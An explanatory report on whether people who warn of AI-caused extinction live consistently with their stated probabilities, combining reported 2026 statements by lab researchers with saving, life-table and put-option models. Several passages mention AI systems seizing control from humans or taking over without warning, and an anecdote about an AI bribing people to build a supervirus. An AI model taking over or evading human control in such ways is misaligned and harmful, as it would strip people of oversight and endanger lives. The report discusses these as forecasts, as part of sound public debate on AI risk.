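# Do people who warn that AI may soon kill everyone act as if they believe it?

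## What do AI doomers say, and what is the charge against them?

"AI doomer" is an informal and often dismissive name for someone who thinks artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of causing human extinction. The usual threshold is about 10%, a convention that the essay *Varieties of doom* describes and disputes. Many people above that threshold reject the label, and this report uses the word neutrally. They include campaigners who want to outlaw the technology, academics, and several senior staff at frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models.

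Critics often argue that doomers cannot really believe their own warnings, because they don't live like people who expect everyone to die soon. Doomers, the critics say, save for retirement, hold ordinary investments, stay calm, and quite often build or sell the technology they warn about. This consistency argument is about whether doomers are sincere. They could be sincere and still be wrong, and how likely extinction is remains a separate dispute.

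### The warnings of September 2026

The argument is older than 2026, but it reached a mass audience that September. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at everything, and that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade.

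Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger still leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Anthropic was doing what it could, he wrote, but it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Coxon's post had passed 150 million views two days later, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), which also notes that he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. But Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. It also made the critics' question harder to avoid, because Coxon had at least quit, while Hubinger kept working at a company that builds AI even though he thought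 the technology had a better than one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within ten years.

Other lab employees joined in over the next two days. Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his own probability for literal extinction but found the pace terrifying. At the end of the month, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, described video testimonials that the nonprofit Palisade Research had gathered from current and former lab staff. The staff insisted that their fear was sincere and not marketing. One of them, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that figure "ridiculously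 high".

In November Paul Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, as Gibbs reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026). This is a weaker claim than a forecast that most of them will die that way, because the most likely cause of death can have a share far below half. Heart disease, the leading cause of death in the United States, accounts for only about a fifth of deaths.

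### What the numbers cover

Hubinger's figure is a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is a degree of belief and can't be measured, because there are no past cases to count. Axios notes that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. *Varieties of doom* says its author sometimes gave 12% in private conversation, with the caveat that "doom" combined several different ideas.

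These figures need careful reading because they refer to different outcomes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That is not a probability of extinction, but a hurried reader will take it for one because Axios prints it beside extinction estimates from Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, at about 10% for the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A takeover need not kill everyone. Axios quotes Christiano as saying that "most people could die" if humans permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

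Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a still broader forecast. According to *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), he wrote in November that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment would stop his readers from going about life normally. They might be dead or enslaved, or living through collateral damage such as a major war or the release of bioweapons. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes nearly the same words to Christiano. Wennerberg's attribution looks safer, because he describes the post, the forecast that prompted it and a journalist's reply to it. Whoever wrote the words, reporting the 20% as the chance of extinction within a year overstates the claim.

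Some forecasts are also conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, are the best-known pessimists. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence would almost certainly end human life if someone built it with today's methods. *The Problem*, which they wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), similarly calls extinction "the expected outcome" on that condition. Soares gave a lower number when asked on a podcast for an unconditional forecast. He put the chance that "we don't have a decade" at more than 50%, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. The two answers are compatible because the unconditional forecast includes the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence in that time, or that someone finds better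 methods first. Soares says he does not think the outcome is inevitable.

The same person may also give different numbers. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable figure to give governments. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was "more than 50%". Bensinger and colleagues quote both remarks. Axios gives his estimate as 10–20%, and in the week of Coxon's resignation he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate.

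| Who | What happens | Period | Stated chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | ten years | over 10% | Zeteo |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | twenty years | 10% | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton | human extinction | none attached | 10–20% | Axios |
| Elon Musk | human extinction | none attached | up to 20% | Axios |
| Neel Nanda | human extinction | none attached | at least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
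| Dario Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | none attached | 25% | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | next year | about 10% | Constantin |
| Buck Shlegeris | death, enslavement or collateral damage that ends normal life | one year | "maybe 20%" | Wennerberg |
| Nate Soares | humanity does not last the decade | ten years | over 50% | Gioino |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI ends human life, if someone builds superintelligence with today's methods | none attached | almost certain | Gioino |

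Other warnings give dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published an update in November 2026. By Wennerberg's account, the group expects that on the current path an AI able to match the staff of an AI lab will arrive during 2027. Such a system could start improving itself, and if that happens, the group concludes, "we're in a very bad position". Such a date can frighten readers as much as a percentage does, but it isn't an estimate of how likely extinction is.

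Everyone in the table chose to speak in public, and journalists pass on startling numbers. A survey avoids part of that problem. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers and got 738 responses. *The Doom Cartel*, an episode of the podcast Shared Hallucination, reports the results second-hand. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of society, which is a broader outcome than extinction alone, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. The typical respondent was therefore not a doomer, but nearly half held a view that would get them called one if they stated it publicly. This is decent evidence that a 10% estimate was not a fringe opinion among researchers in 2022, but the survey predates ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what they think now.

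### The charge

The psychologist Paul Bloom tells a story that has become a favourite illustration of the charge against AI doomers. At a festival panel on AI, he heard a computer science professor put the chance of human extinction within about ten years at 99%. The professor was an energetic and funny speaker, and he got laughs by describing how an AI could use bitcoin to bribe people into making a supervirus. Bloom later asked him how this view affected his own life, including whether he was saving for his children's education or for retirement. The professor avoided the questions. Bloom grants that this was fair, since the answers were none of Bloom's business, but he suspects the professor saw the point of the questions and did not want to admit that his belief had made no difference to how he lived.

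Bloom never learned whether the professor had a pension, so the story rests on a guess about a silence. The question is still a natural one, and after Coxon's resignation it reached the newspapers, in a column headed The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), which went on to ask whether the writer should invest in a pension. (The headline's figure matches neither man's statement. Hubinger's 10% covered ten years, and Coxon gave the end of the decade without a number.)

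Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Someone who believed that AI was likely to kill everyone soon would do A.
2. This person does not do A.
3. So this person does not believe it.

A can be almost any action. For Bloom's professor it was to stop saving, and for Hubinger it would be to resign. The argument is valid, so a defender of the doomers must deny step 1 or step 2. Step 2 is a factual claim about one person's life and has to be checked. Step 1 is a claim about what someone who holds a given belief should do. What a person should do if they put the risk at 99% within ten years may be quite different from what they should do at 10%, or at 10% with no period specified, so a version of the argument that works against Bloom's professor may not work against Hubinger.

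The critics' reasoning is what economists call revealed preference, which means inferring what people want or believe from what they choose. Anyone can say "20%" on a podcast without giving anything up, but cashing in a pension or leaving a well-paid job is expensive, so critics trust such choices more than stated probabilities.

Critics point to four things: doomers' private lives, their investments and bets, their work, and the desperate acts they do not commit. Private life comes up most often, and Bloom's two questions are about it. A blog post of March 2026, *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity*, claims that no doomers have changed their lives and that they live as they did five, ten or twenty years ago. That is false, since Soares stopped paying into his retirement account about a decade ago, but many critics have the same impression. Private life also includes how calm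 a person seems. Wennerberg writes that if he gave extinction next year a 10–50% chance, he would be out of his mind with fear, and he finds it strange to meet people who say such things and then make charts. To him, Hubinger's post had the tone of a fun little fact about Anthropic's staff. He also cites Joe Bernstein, a *New York Times* reporter, who wondered at the state of mind of a person who thinks the apocalypse is near and responds with a long, carefully worded tweet.

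Another charge concerns money. The economist Tyler Cowen has repeatedly asked why people who foresee catastrophe do not bet on it in the financial markets, for instance by shorting shares to profit when prices fall. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, has pressed them to make personal bets. On this view, people who keep an ordinary portfolio are investing as if they expect no catastrophe, which contradicts what they say.

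Critics make the charge most angrily about the work doomers do. After Christiano's Toronto lecture, Dellinger (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* that such a remark makes one want to ask why Christiano and his colleagues are "continuing to build the death machine". Wilkins compares Christiano to an engineer in *Terminator 2* who learns that his work will annihilate humanity and keeps going to the office anyway. Critics often add a charge of hypocrisy, of taking part in the conduct one warns against. This is a separate charge, because a hypocrite may fully believe the warning.

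The last kind consists of things doomers do not do. Wilkins asks why these researchers, if they truly thought their company's products could wipe out humanity, would not spend every waking hour ripping the wires out of the walls. *AI Doomer Doublethink* makes a related objection to the doomers' reasoning. Doomers argue that the danger is so great that the law must forbid superintelligence, and they stop there. The essay objects that no ban could hold in every country capable of building it, so a person who took the premises seriously would have to go further. It says doomers "wisely" decline to do so.

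### Three different conclusions

Critics who agree on the conduct still disagree about what it proves, and they slide easily from one conclusion to another.

Some conclude that the warners are lying, and that they privately think the risk is small but say otherwise because they benefit from doing so. These critics usually suggest that talk of extinction advertises how powerful AI companies' products are. Axios reports that many people read Hubinger's post as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

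Others think that the doomers are deceiving themselves. On this view, Hubinger means what he writes and would say it under oath, but his conviction doesn't affect anything he does. The post on God and the Singularity makes this argument and extends it to religion. Its writer says that if he truly believed death led to endless ecstasy, he would yearn to die. Most believers don't yearn to die, so he concludes that they don't fully believe it either. Bloom's guess about the professor fits self-deception at least as well as it fits lying, because a man may not realize how little a belief affects his decisions until someone asks about his pension.

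A third group concludes that AI is not likely to kill everyone. The consistency argument supports only a conclusion about what the people giving the warning believe. Critics must therefore also assume, though they seldom say so, that these people are well placed to know, so that if even they do not believe the warning, it is probably false.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, reaches the third conclusion without the first two in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy, but he defends Coxon against false stories about his career and liked that the thread showed what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking. Wennerberg presumes that the researchers believe their predictions, without judging whether they are true. He is puzzled that the researchers have so much trouble convincing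 anyone else of their sincerity.

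## How much should a high chance of extinction change a person's saving and plans?

When critics ask a doomer about pensions, they want to know whether someone who believes the forecast would still save for old age out of self-interest.

### From a decade to a year

Forecasts cover different periods, so they are easier to compare when each is converted to an annual hazard, which is the chance that everyone dies in a given year. If someone gives extinction a probability P over ten years, and the danger is the same every year, then the annual hazard h satisfies (1 − h)^10 = 1 − P, because humanity has to survive each of the ten years. When P is low, h is close to P/10, but when P is high, h is much larger than that, so a 99% chance over a decade means 37% a year.

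The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* lists the chance of dying within a year at each age, based on American death rates in 2023. It shows the ages at which people already face a risk this high.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Annual hazard | Age at which a man already faces it | Age at which a woman already faces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 59 | 65 |
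| 20% | 2.2% | 69–70 | 74 |
| 50% | 6.7% | 82 | 84 |
| 99% | 37% | 100 | 102 |

It is normal for a man of 59 to pay into a pension or a woman of 74 to book a holiday for next summer. People in their eighties also plan and hold savings, though this varies a lot from person to person. In *Why Do Some Households Save So Little?*, Leung (2000) notes that at least a fifth of elderly Americans have little or no liquid wealth. Other economists have tried to explain why retired people spend their savings so slowly.

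The comparison is rough. A doomer faces the risk of extinction on top of the ordinary risk of death, so a man of 35 who adds 1.0% to his existing 0.26% has the annual risk of a man of 62. But an old person's risk rises every year, so by the same life table, a man with a 10% chance of dying within ten years is only 54, and a man with a 50% chance is 77.

The annual hazard depends heavily on the period a forecast covers. The headline in The Irish Times applied Hubinger's 10% to the four years or so before the end of 2030, which raises the annual hazard from 1.0% to about 2.4%. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at 10%, which is as high as an 86-year-old man's chance of dying in that time.

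### Why a risk of death works like impatience

The standard economic treatment goes back to Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). In Yaari's model, people weight the enjoyment they expect in a future year by their chance of being alive then. A risk of death therefore has the same effect as impatience, because both make a pleasure now worth more than the same pleasure later.

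In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), Dasgupta and Maskin use the example of a blackbird waiting beside a bush for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them first, so the bird should value the ripe fruit at less than its full worth. If the crows' hazard rate is a constant r, berries worth V at time T are worth e^(−rT)V now. For a person who expects a 10% chance of extinction each decade, a pleasure thirty years away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of what it would otherwise be worth.

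*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews the main families of models that economists use for interest rates. In all of them, a higher risk of extinction makes people want to save less, unless they don't look ahead at all. Leung points out that people who are unsure how long they will live may also save more, in case they outlive their money. But becoming a doomer doesn't raise a person's chance of reaching 100, so it doesn't strengthen that motive.

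Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that a 1% risk of extinction has the same effect on a purely selfish person's plans as a 1% risk of their own death. This is because such a person weights next year by (1 − m)(1 − M), where m is the yearly chance of dying and M is the yearly chance of extinction. The two risks differ for a person who cares about their descendants. That person's own death doesn't waste their savings, because their children inherit them, and in a family of constant size m drops out of the formula. M stays, because extinction kills the heirs as well.

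Annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives, create a second difference. Insurers can pay the survivors generously because other buyers die early. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* shows that when people can buy annuities at a fair price, the risk of death does not change how they choose between spending now and later. No insurer can offer such an annuity against extinction, since there would be no survivors to pay. So the life table somewhat understates how much a doomer should change their plans, especially a doomer with children.

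### How much less to save

A small model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose life has two periods, work and retirement. A worker earns an income, saves a share s of it, and lives on the savings later. Suppose also that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, a common assumption under which every doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. The worker then chooses s to maximize

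ln(1 − s) + b(1 − p) ln(Rs)

where p is the chance of extinction before retirement and R is what each saved dollar grows into. The number b is the weight the worker gives to retirement for all other reasons, including impatience, the length of retirement and the ordinary risk of dying first. At the best choice, one more dollar saved costs as much satisfaction now as it adds, on average, later. That condition is 1/(1 − s) = b(1 − p)/s, which gives

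s = b(1 − p) / (1 + b(1 − p))

The return, R, does not affect the share of income saved. A higher return makes saving more rewarding but also means that less of it is needed, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel. If the worker would save 15% of income with no fear of extinction, b is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176.

| Chance of extinction before retirement | Share of income saved | On a salary of $60,000 |
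|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% | $9,000 |
| 10% | 13.7% | $8,220 |
| 20% | 12.4% | $7,420 |
| 50% | 8.1% | $4,860 |
| 99% | 0.2% | $110 |

A worker who comes to believe in a 10% chance of extinction should therefore save about $65 a month less, a change no friend or journalist would notice. *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026) puts the chance that an American worker who turns 20 this year will die before normal retirement age at 13%, or 17% for a man. Young men therefore already face nearly the risk in the 20% row from ordinary causes, and people still normally advise them to start a pension.

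The model is harder to apply to young people, because p is the chance of extinction before retirement, while most doomers' forecasts cover ten years or less. Take a 30-year-old who will retire at 67. If an annual hazard of 1.0% continued for all 37 years, p would be 32% and the right saving rate would be 10.7%. At 2.2% a year, p would be 56% and the rate 7.2%. At 6.7% a year, p would be 92% and the rate only 1.3%.

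Most doomers probably don't believe in a constant hazard, though. Their forecasts are mostly about the arrival of superintelligence, and the danger may fall if humanity survives that. Dasgupta and Maskin also describe an argument by Peter Sozou that someone who doesn't know the hazard should lower their estimate of it the longer the disaster fails to come. Such a person should discount the distant future less steeply than a constant hazard implies. In the extreme case of a doomer who sees a 10% chance of extinction this decade and none afterwards, p is 10% at any age and the table applies unchanged.

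### What survivors would need

The model assumes that survivors will have ordinary retirements. Few people who expect superintelligence think so, and the kind of world they expect if they survive can matter more for saving than the risk of extinction does.

People might also save less because they expect survivors to be rich. Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, discusses Elon Musk's vision of machines that produce so much, so cheaply, that people need far less money to live. To add this to the model, we can assume that every survivor gets a guaranteed retirement income worth a share g of working income in today's money. The saving rate becomes (b(1 − p) − g)/(1 + b(1 − p)). An optimist who sees no risk of extinction and expects g to be 10% should save 6.5%, which is less than the 8.1% for a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 50% and expects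 no such income.

Survivors might instead have no wages and badly need capital. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI diverts income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and households that are wealthier when the technology arrives control more of them. Anyone who expects this has a reason to build up wealth beforehand. Suppose that survivors would have to live on their savings for twice as long as they had planned, with total earnings unchanged. That doubles b. For someone who puts extinction at 50%, this cancels the halving due to the chance of extinction, and they should save 15%, the same as someone who puts it at zero.

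A critic therefore can't infer a person's p(doom) from a pension statement without also knowing what that person expects for the survivors. The exception is when p is close to 100%. At 99%, doubling b raises the saving rate only from 0.2% to 0.4%.

Retirement accounts are also easier to withdraw from than the critics' question implies. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, writes that emptying an American account early incurs a 10% penalty plus the tax due, and takes about a week. He adds that after a few years the tax advantages are worth more than the penalty. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, savers can withdraw what they paid into a Roth 401(k) without further tax if their employer lets them move it to another type of account. The Roth 401(k) is a workplace account that Americans fund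 from taxed income.

Employer matching strengthens the case for paying into a retirement account. If an employer matches every dollar, $1,000 becomes $2,000 at once, or $1,800 before tax if the worker withdraws it early and pays the 10% penalty. A worker who expected the world to end in five years, and who could keep the match after leaving the job, would still do well to pay in and withdraw the money in year three.

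### Degrees, careers and children

Education, like saving, means giving something up now for a benefit later. Chow and colleagues review evidence that people adjust both when their life expectancy changes. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on schooling as a new life-extending AIDS therapy reached their areas. When researchers there told people who were too pessimistic about their own survival that they could expect to live longer, those people invested more in crops and livestock. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, and each extra year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%.

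The review's example of bad news is Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to around 60. People who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. They are the closest parallel to a young doomer, though not an exact one, because they also expect years of illness before they die. An American man of 20 can expect another 57 years. A 50% chance of dying during the next decade takes away about 26 of them on average, which is more than the Huntington's gene does. A 10% chance takes away about five. So a student who puts extinction at 50% and changes no plans is behaving a little strangely, but one would expect little change from a student who puts it at 10%.

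The length of a course also affects whether it is worth taking. At the annual hazards worked out above, the chance of extinction before the end of a four-year degree is 4% for someone who puts the ten-year chance at 10%, 24% for someone who puts it at 50%, and 84% for someone who puts it at 99%. For training that takes ten years, the risk is the full ten-year figure, so someone who puts it at 50% should want a very good salary at the end or enjoy the training for its own sake.

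AI might also make a qualification worthless by taking over the job it leads to. For a student with a low p(doom), that may be a bigger worry than extinction. Mowshowitz suggests taking AI into account when choosing a new career, but not abandoning a current job.

The saving model fits children badly because a pension pays nothing for decades, while a child matters to its parents from the first day, so less of the value depends on years that may never come. But the forecast still matters for the child's own prospects. If the danger continued at the same rate, a parent who put the risk of extinction at 10% per decade would expect a baby born today to have an 83% chance of reaching 18. At 50% per decade, the chance would be 29%.

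People who agree on those odds can still disagree about whether to have children. Mowshowitz tells people to have them, partly because he would rather exist for a short time than never exist. A commenter on his post decided against it, to avoid having children who would die early. They disagree about whether a short life is worth starting, and a forecast can't settle that. So having a baby is even weaker evidence about a doomer's sincerity than having a pension.

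### Planning for the worlds in which one survives

Doomers have given each other practical advice for years, most of it conservative. Mowshowitz believes that an artificial general intelligence built reasonably soon would very likely destroy everything of value, but his central advice is that normal life is worth living. He tells readers to keep saving most of what they otherwise would and to avoid debt other than a mortgage.

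Some of his reasons are about money. The benefits of spending early diminish quickly, and even the most extreme forecasts he had seen by 2023 left enough time for the bills to come due. Others are psychological. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or perhaps a month, then feels empty. He also expects people who aren't ready for a normal future to worry about it, and to find it hard to admit a mistake after staking everything on being right. He does allow some adjustment, such as doing the most important things on a bucket list sooner.

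Others give the same advice on the grounds that savings make no difference if everyone dies, so a saver should plan for the futures in which people survive. Annapurna (2026), *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, put that question to LessWrong readers in November. One reader replied that even somebody with an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case they would have their whole life ahead of them.

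This is partly right, but taken literally it would justify too much saving. A saver gives up spending now whether or not they survive, and gets something back only if they do. The model takes both into account and gives a saving rate of 3.4% when p is 80%. The person in the example should therefore plan for the 20% chance of survival, but put much less money into that plan than a neighbour who expects to live.

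*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before retirement, and saving that percentage of the normal amount. At even odds the rule gives 7.5%, close to the two-period model's 8.1%. But the rule counts any transformative AI, good or bad. A person who is almost sure that such AI will come, and who gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone, would save almost nothing under the rule and 13.7% under the model. The rule makes sense only if survivors will be well off without savings. The author partly concedes this by making an exception for people who expect to lose their jobs to automation, and another for those with a generous employer match.

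Advice to carry on much as before is convenient for the people who give it, and a critic may suspect that they started from the conclusion. Mowshowitz himself thinks that worried people rarely respond in proportion to their beliefs, and that many put the risk out of mind and live as if it did not exist. Jeff Kaufman comes close to admitting this in *Personal AI Planning*. He expects serious changes within two to five years and takes them into account in his work on detecting pathogens, but he writes that he has basically been ignoring them in other parts of his life. The advice can still be sound when people follow it for poor reasons, and the arithmetic supports it at moderate probabilities of extinction.

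### Which beliefs fit a normal life

A self-interested person who believes there is a 10% or 20% chance of extinction over a decade could still live an almost entirely normal life. They would have reason to save slightly less and to be a little more reluctant to start a long course of training. If Hubinger has a pension, his critics can't infer from it whether he meant what he wrote.

Self-interest also doesn't require a person at these odds to drop everything and fight the danger. Growiec and Prettner find that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and therefore less willing to give something up now for safety later, unless they believe a particular measure would work. A doomer who wants to save other people has stronger reasons to act, but those reasons mainly affect the choice of work.

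Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% over a decade can still have a job, a home and a family, but they should cut their saving by nearly half, or by much more if they are young and expect the danger to persist. Soares's estimate of the chance is in this range. Someone with such an estimate who saves exactly as before should explain why to critics, and expecting survivors to need capital would be a good reason.

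At 99% within ten years, spending less today to save for retirement makes no sense on any of these assumptions. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics that when people say the world is definitely ending very soon, their words alone are weak evidence of belief, and one should check whether they follow through. He objects only when critics apply the same test to people who say that it might end and that nobody knows when. Even near-certainty wouldn't oblige anyone to be miserable or stop seeing friends, since the enjoyment comes now. But Bloom's questions to his professor were fair. If the man was still going without things he wanted in order to fund a pension, either he had not thought it through or he did not mean 99%.

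## Should doomers bet against the market, or against their critics?

A doomer who sees moderate odds of extinction has little reason to save less, but might still have reason to invest differently. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued this for years. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2023), he wrote that if AI is going to end the world, there will probably be a period of alarm first. People who see it coming could profit by betting that the market will fall and by holding assets that gain when prices swing sharply. Cowen had asked AI pessimists whether they had adjusted their portfolios, and almost all said no. He took this as a sign that they were too sensible to apply probabilities to every decision.

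Cowen was less kind a year later in *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. It lists ten excuses he had heard from doomers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good by calculation). Some told him that they did not know when the world would end. Others asked what they would need money for if it did, or said they had already done well from shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips. Cowen called all ten "first-order wrong". He gave credit to one pessimist, the writer Aella, for being in essence short the market, but said he had never heard anyone promise to study finance and look for a workable way to do this.

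### Cowen's case for put options

Cowen now recommends buying put options, which is less risky than short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later, so the losses have no limit if prices keep rising. A put option is a contract that pays its holder if a share or index falls below a set price by a set date, and the holder can lose only what the option cost. If the set price is far below today's, the option is "out of the money" and cheap.

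In *Mistakes in financial economics*, an August 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen tells worriers to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keep the rest of their money in shares. If nothing happens, he says, they can think of the puts as a mistaken insurance policy. He argues that most bad AI scenarios pass through "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe", when share prices would collapse while people were still alive to collect.

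Cowen thinks buying shares proves little about sincerity, because buyers who are wrong about AI still earn a normal return. Puts lose money if the buyer is wrong, but few worriers buy them. Cowen suggests that deep down the worriers sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

Whether a doomer should want the puts depends on the price. Options were fairly cheap that month. *Monday's After-Hours Advancers and Decliners* (Kass, 2026) reports that the VIX, an index of how much movement option prices imply for US shares over the next month, closed at 15.85 on 24 August. Its long-run average is closer to 20. Sellers charge more than the VIX suggests for protection against a very large fall, so suppose that a one-year put on a fall of more than 30% costs 1% of the value of the shares it covers. (The Black–Scholes formula gives about that price if volatility is 27% and interest is ignored.)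 At that price, $10,000 buys protection on $1 million of shares.

| Fall in the index when the puts expire | Payout on $10,000 of puts | Yearly chance of such a fall at which the buyer breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or less | nothing | – |
| 40% | $100,000 | 10% |
| 50% | $200,000 | 5% |
| 70% | $400,000 | 2.5% |
| 90% | $600,000 | 1.7% |

Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year. Even if the market always halved before extinction, in time for him to collect, he would get back only 20 cents on average for each dollar he spent betting against the market. To break even on AI alone, he would have to think that AI-related market crashes that people survive are four times as likely as extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% over a decade would break even if the market halved first in three-quarters of cases.

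The table slightly understates the value of the puts, because they also pay out in ordinary crashes. People also sensibly buy insurance that loses money on average, since they need money more after a disaster. But at these prices, someone with a 10% p(doom) isn't making an obvious mistake by not buying puts, so Cowen can't conclude much from the omission.

The sum is not trivial either. The worker on $60,000 in the earlier example saved $9,000 a year in total, less than Cowen's upper figure. Over ten uneventful years, $10,000 a year invested at 5% above inflation would grow to about $126,000, while the same money spent on puts would leave nothing. Cowen observes in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that if the world ends suddenly, buyers who paid for their puts out of savings die without having spent any less on themselves. That is true, but they bear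 the whole cost if they survive and no crash comes, which most doomers who put the chance of doom below 50% consider the most likely outcome.

### Doomers who expect a boom first

Cowen's August post was a reply to Tom Chivers, a science journalist. Chivers thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a smaller risk that it kills everyone, which would make shorting pointless. This is a good argument against short selling but not against buying puts, because a person can own shares for the boom and a few puts for the crash. If the market rose 60% and then halved, someone who had renewed their puts each year at higher strike prices would get a payout when it fell.

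Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investment tips he gets from people worried about AI safety are mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic for the shares, which he did not. Some recommend buying large amounts of out-of-the-money call options on index funds. These options pay if prices rise above a set level.

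Yglesias says the worriers believe that AI will transform the economy and that this has some chance of causing extinction. He argues that the first belief matters far more to an investor, and that the opposite view in the markets is that AI is a bubble. He predicted that this argument would not satisfy Cowen, and he finds it a little embarrassing that the worriers' portfolios look so much like the optimists'.

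The calls still answer part of Cowen's complaint. He dismisses long positions as easy bets because they earn a normal return even when their owner is wrong, but an out-of-the-money call expires worthless unless prices rise a great deal. Concentrated holdings of AI shares are also risky. Cowen wrote in The Free Press in August that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI, had lost $35 billion in two weeks of July. People who make these investments are risking money on the belief that AI will be extremely powerful, but an optimist would buy the same things, so the investments are not evidence that the buyers expect AI to kill anyone.

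A formal model supports staying invested. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), a repost of an analysis from the blog Model Thinking, gives an investor a bond, an AI share and a non-AI share. In the simplest version of such a model, with one kind of share, the best fraction of wealth to hold in shares is

(expected return on shares − return on bonds) / (risk aversion × variance of share returns)

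If shares are expected to beat bonds by 5 percentage points, with a volatility of 20% and a risk aversion of 2, the formula puts 0.05/(2 × 0.04), or 62.5%, of the investor's savings in shares. The chance of extinction is not in the formula because it works like impatience, affecting how much the investor saves but not how they divide those savings. The analysis is therefore titled "The end times portfolio is long", meaning that the investor still holds shares.

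This result doesn't refute Cowen, because it assumes that the returns and risks of shares stay the same over time. Cowen thinks they would get much worse just before the end.

### Whether a crash would come in time

So the argument over puts is largely about which events would come before a catastrophe. It helps to set out the main possibilities.

| What happens | Share prices | Do the puts pay? | Can the holder use the money? |
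|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings a lasting boom | rise | no | – |
| AI disappoints and a bubble bursts | crash | yes | yes |
| An AI disaster frightens investors, and humanity recovers | crash | yes | yes |
| An AI disaster frightens investors, and extinction follows | crash | yes | briefly |
| AI-run companies prosper while people lose control | rise | no | – |
| AI takes over without warning | no fall until the end | no | no |

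Puts are useful in only two or three of these scenarios. They are of little use to a doomer who mainly expects a boom or a sudden takeover.

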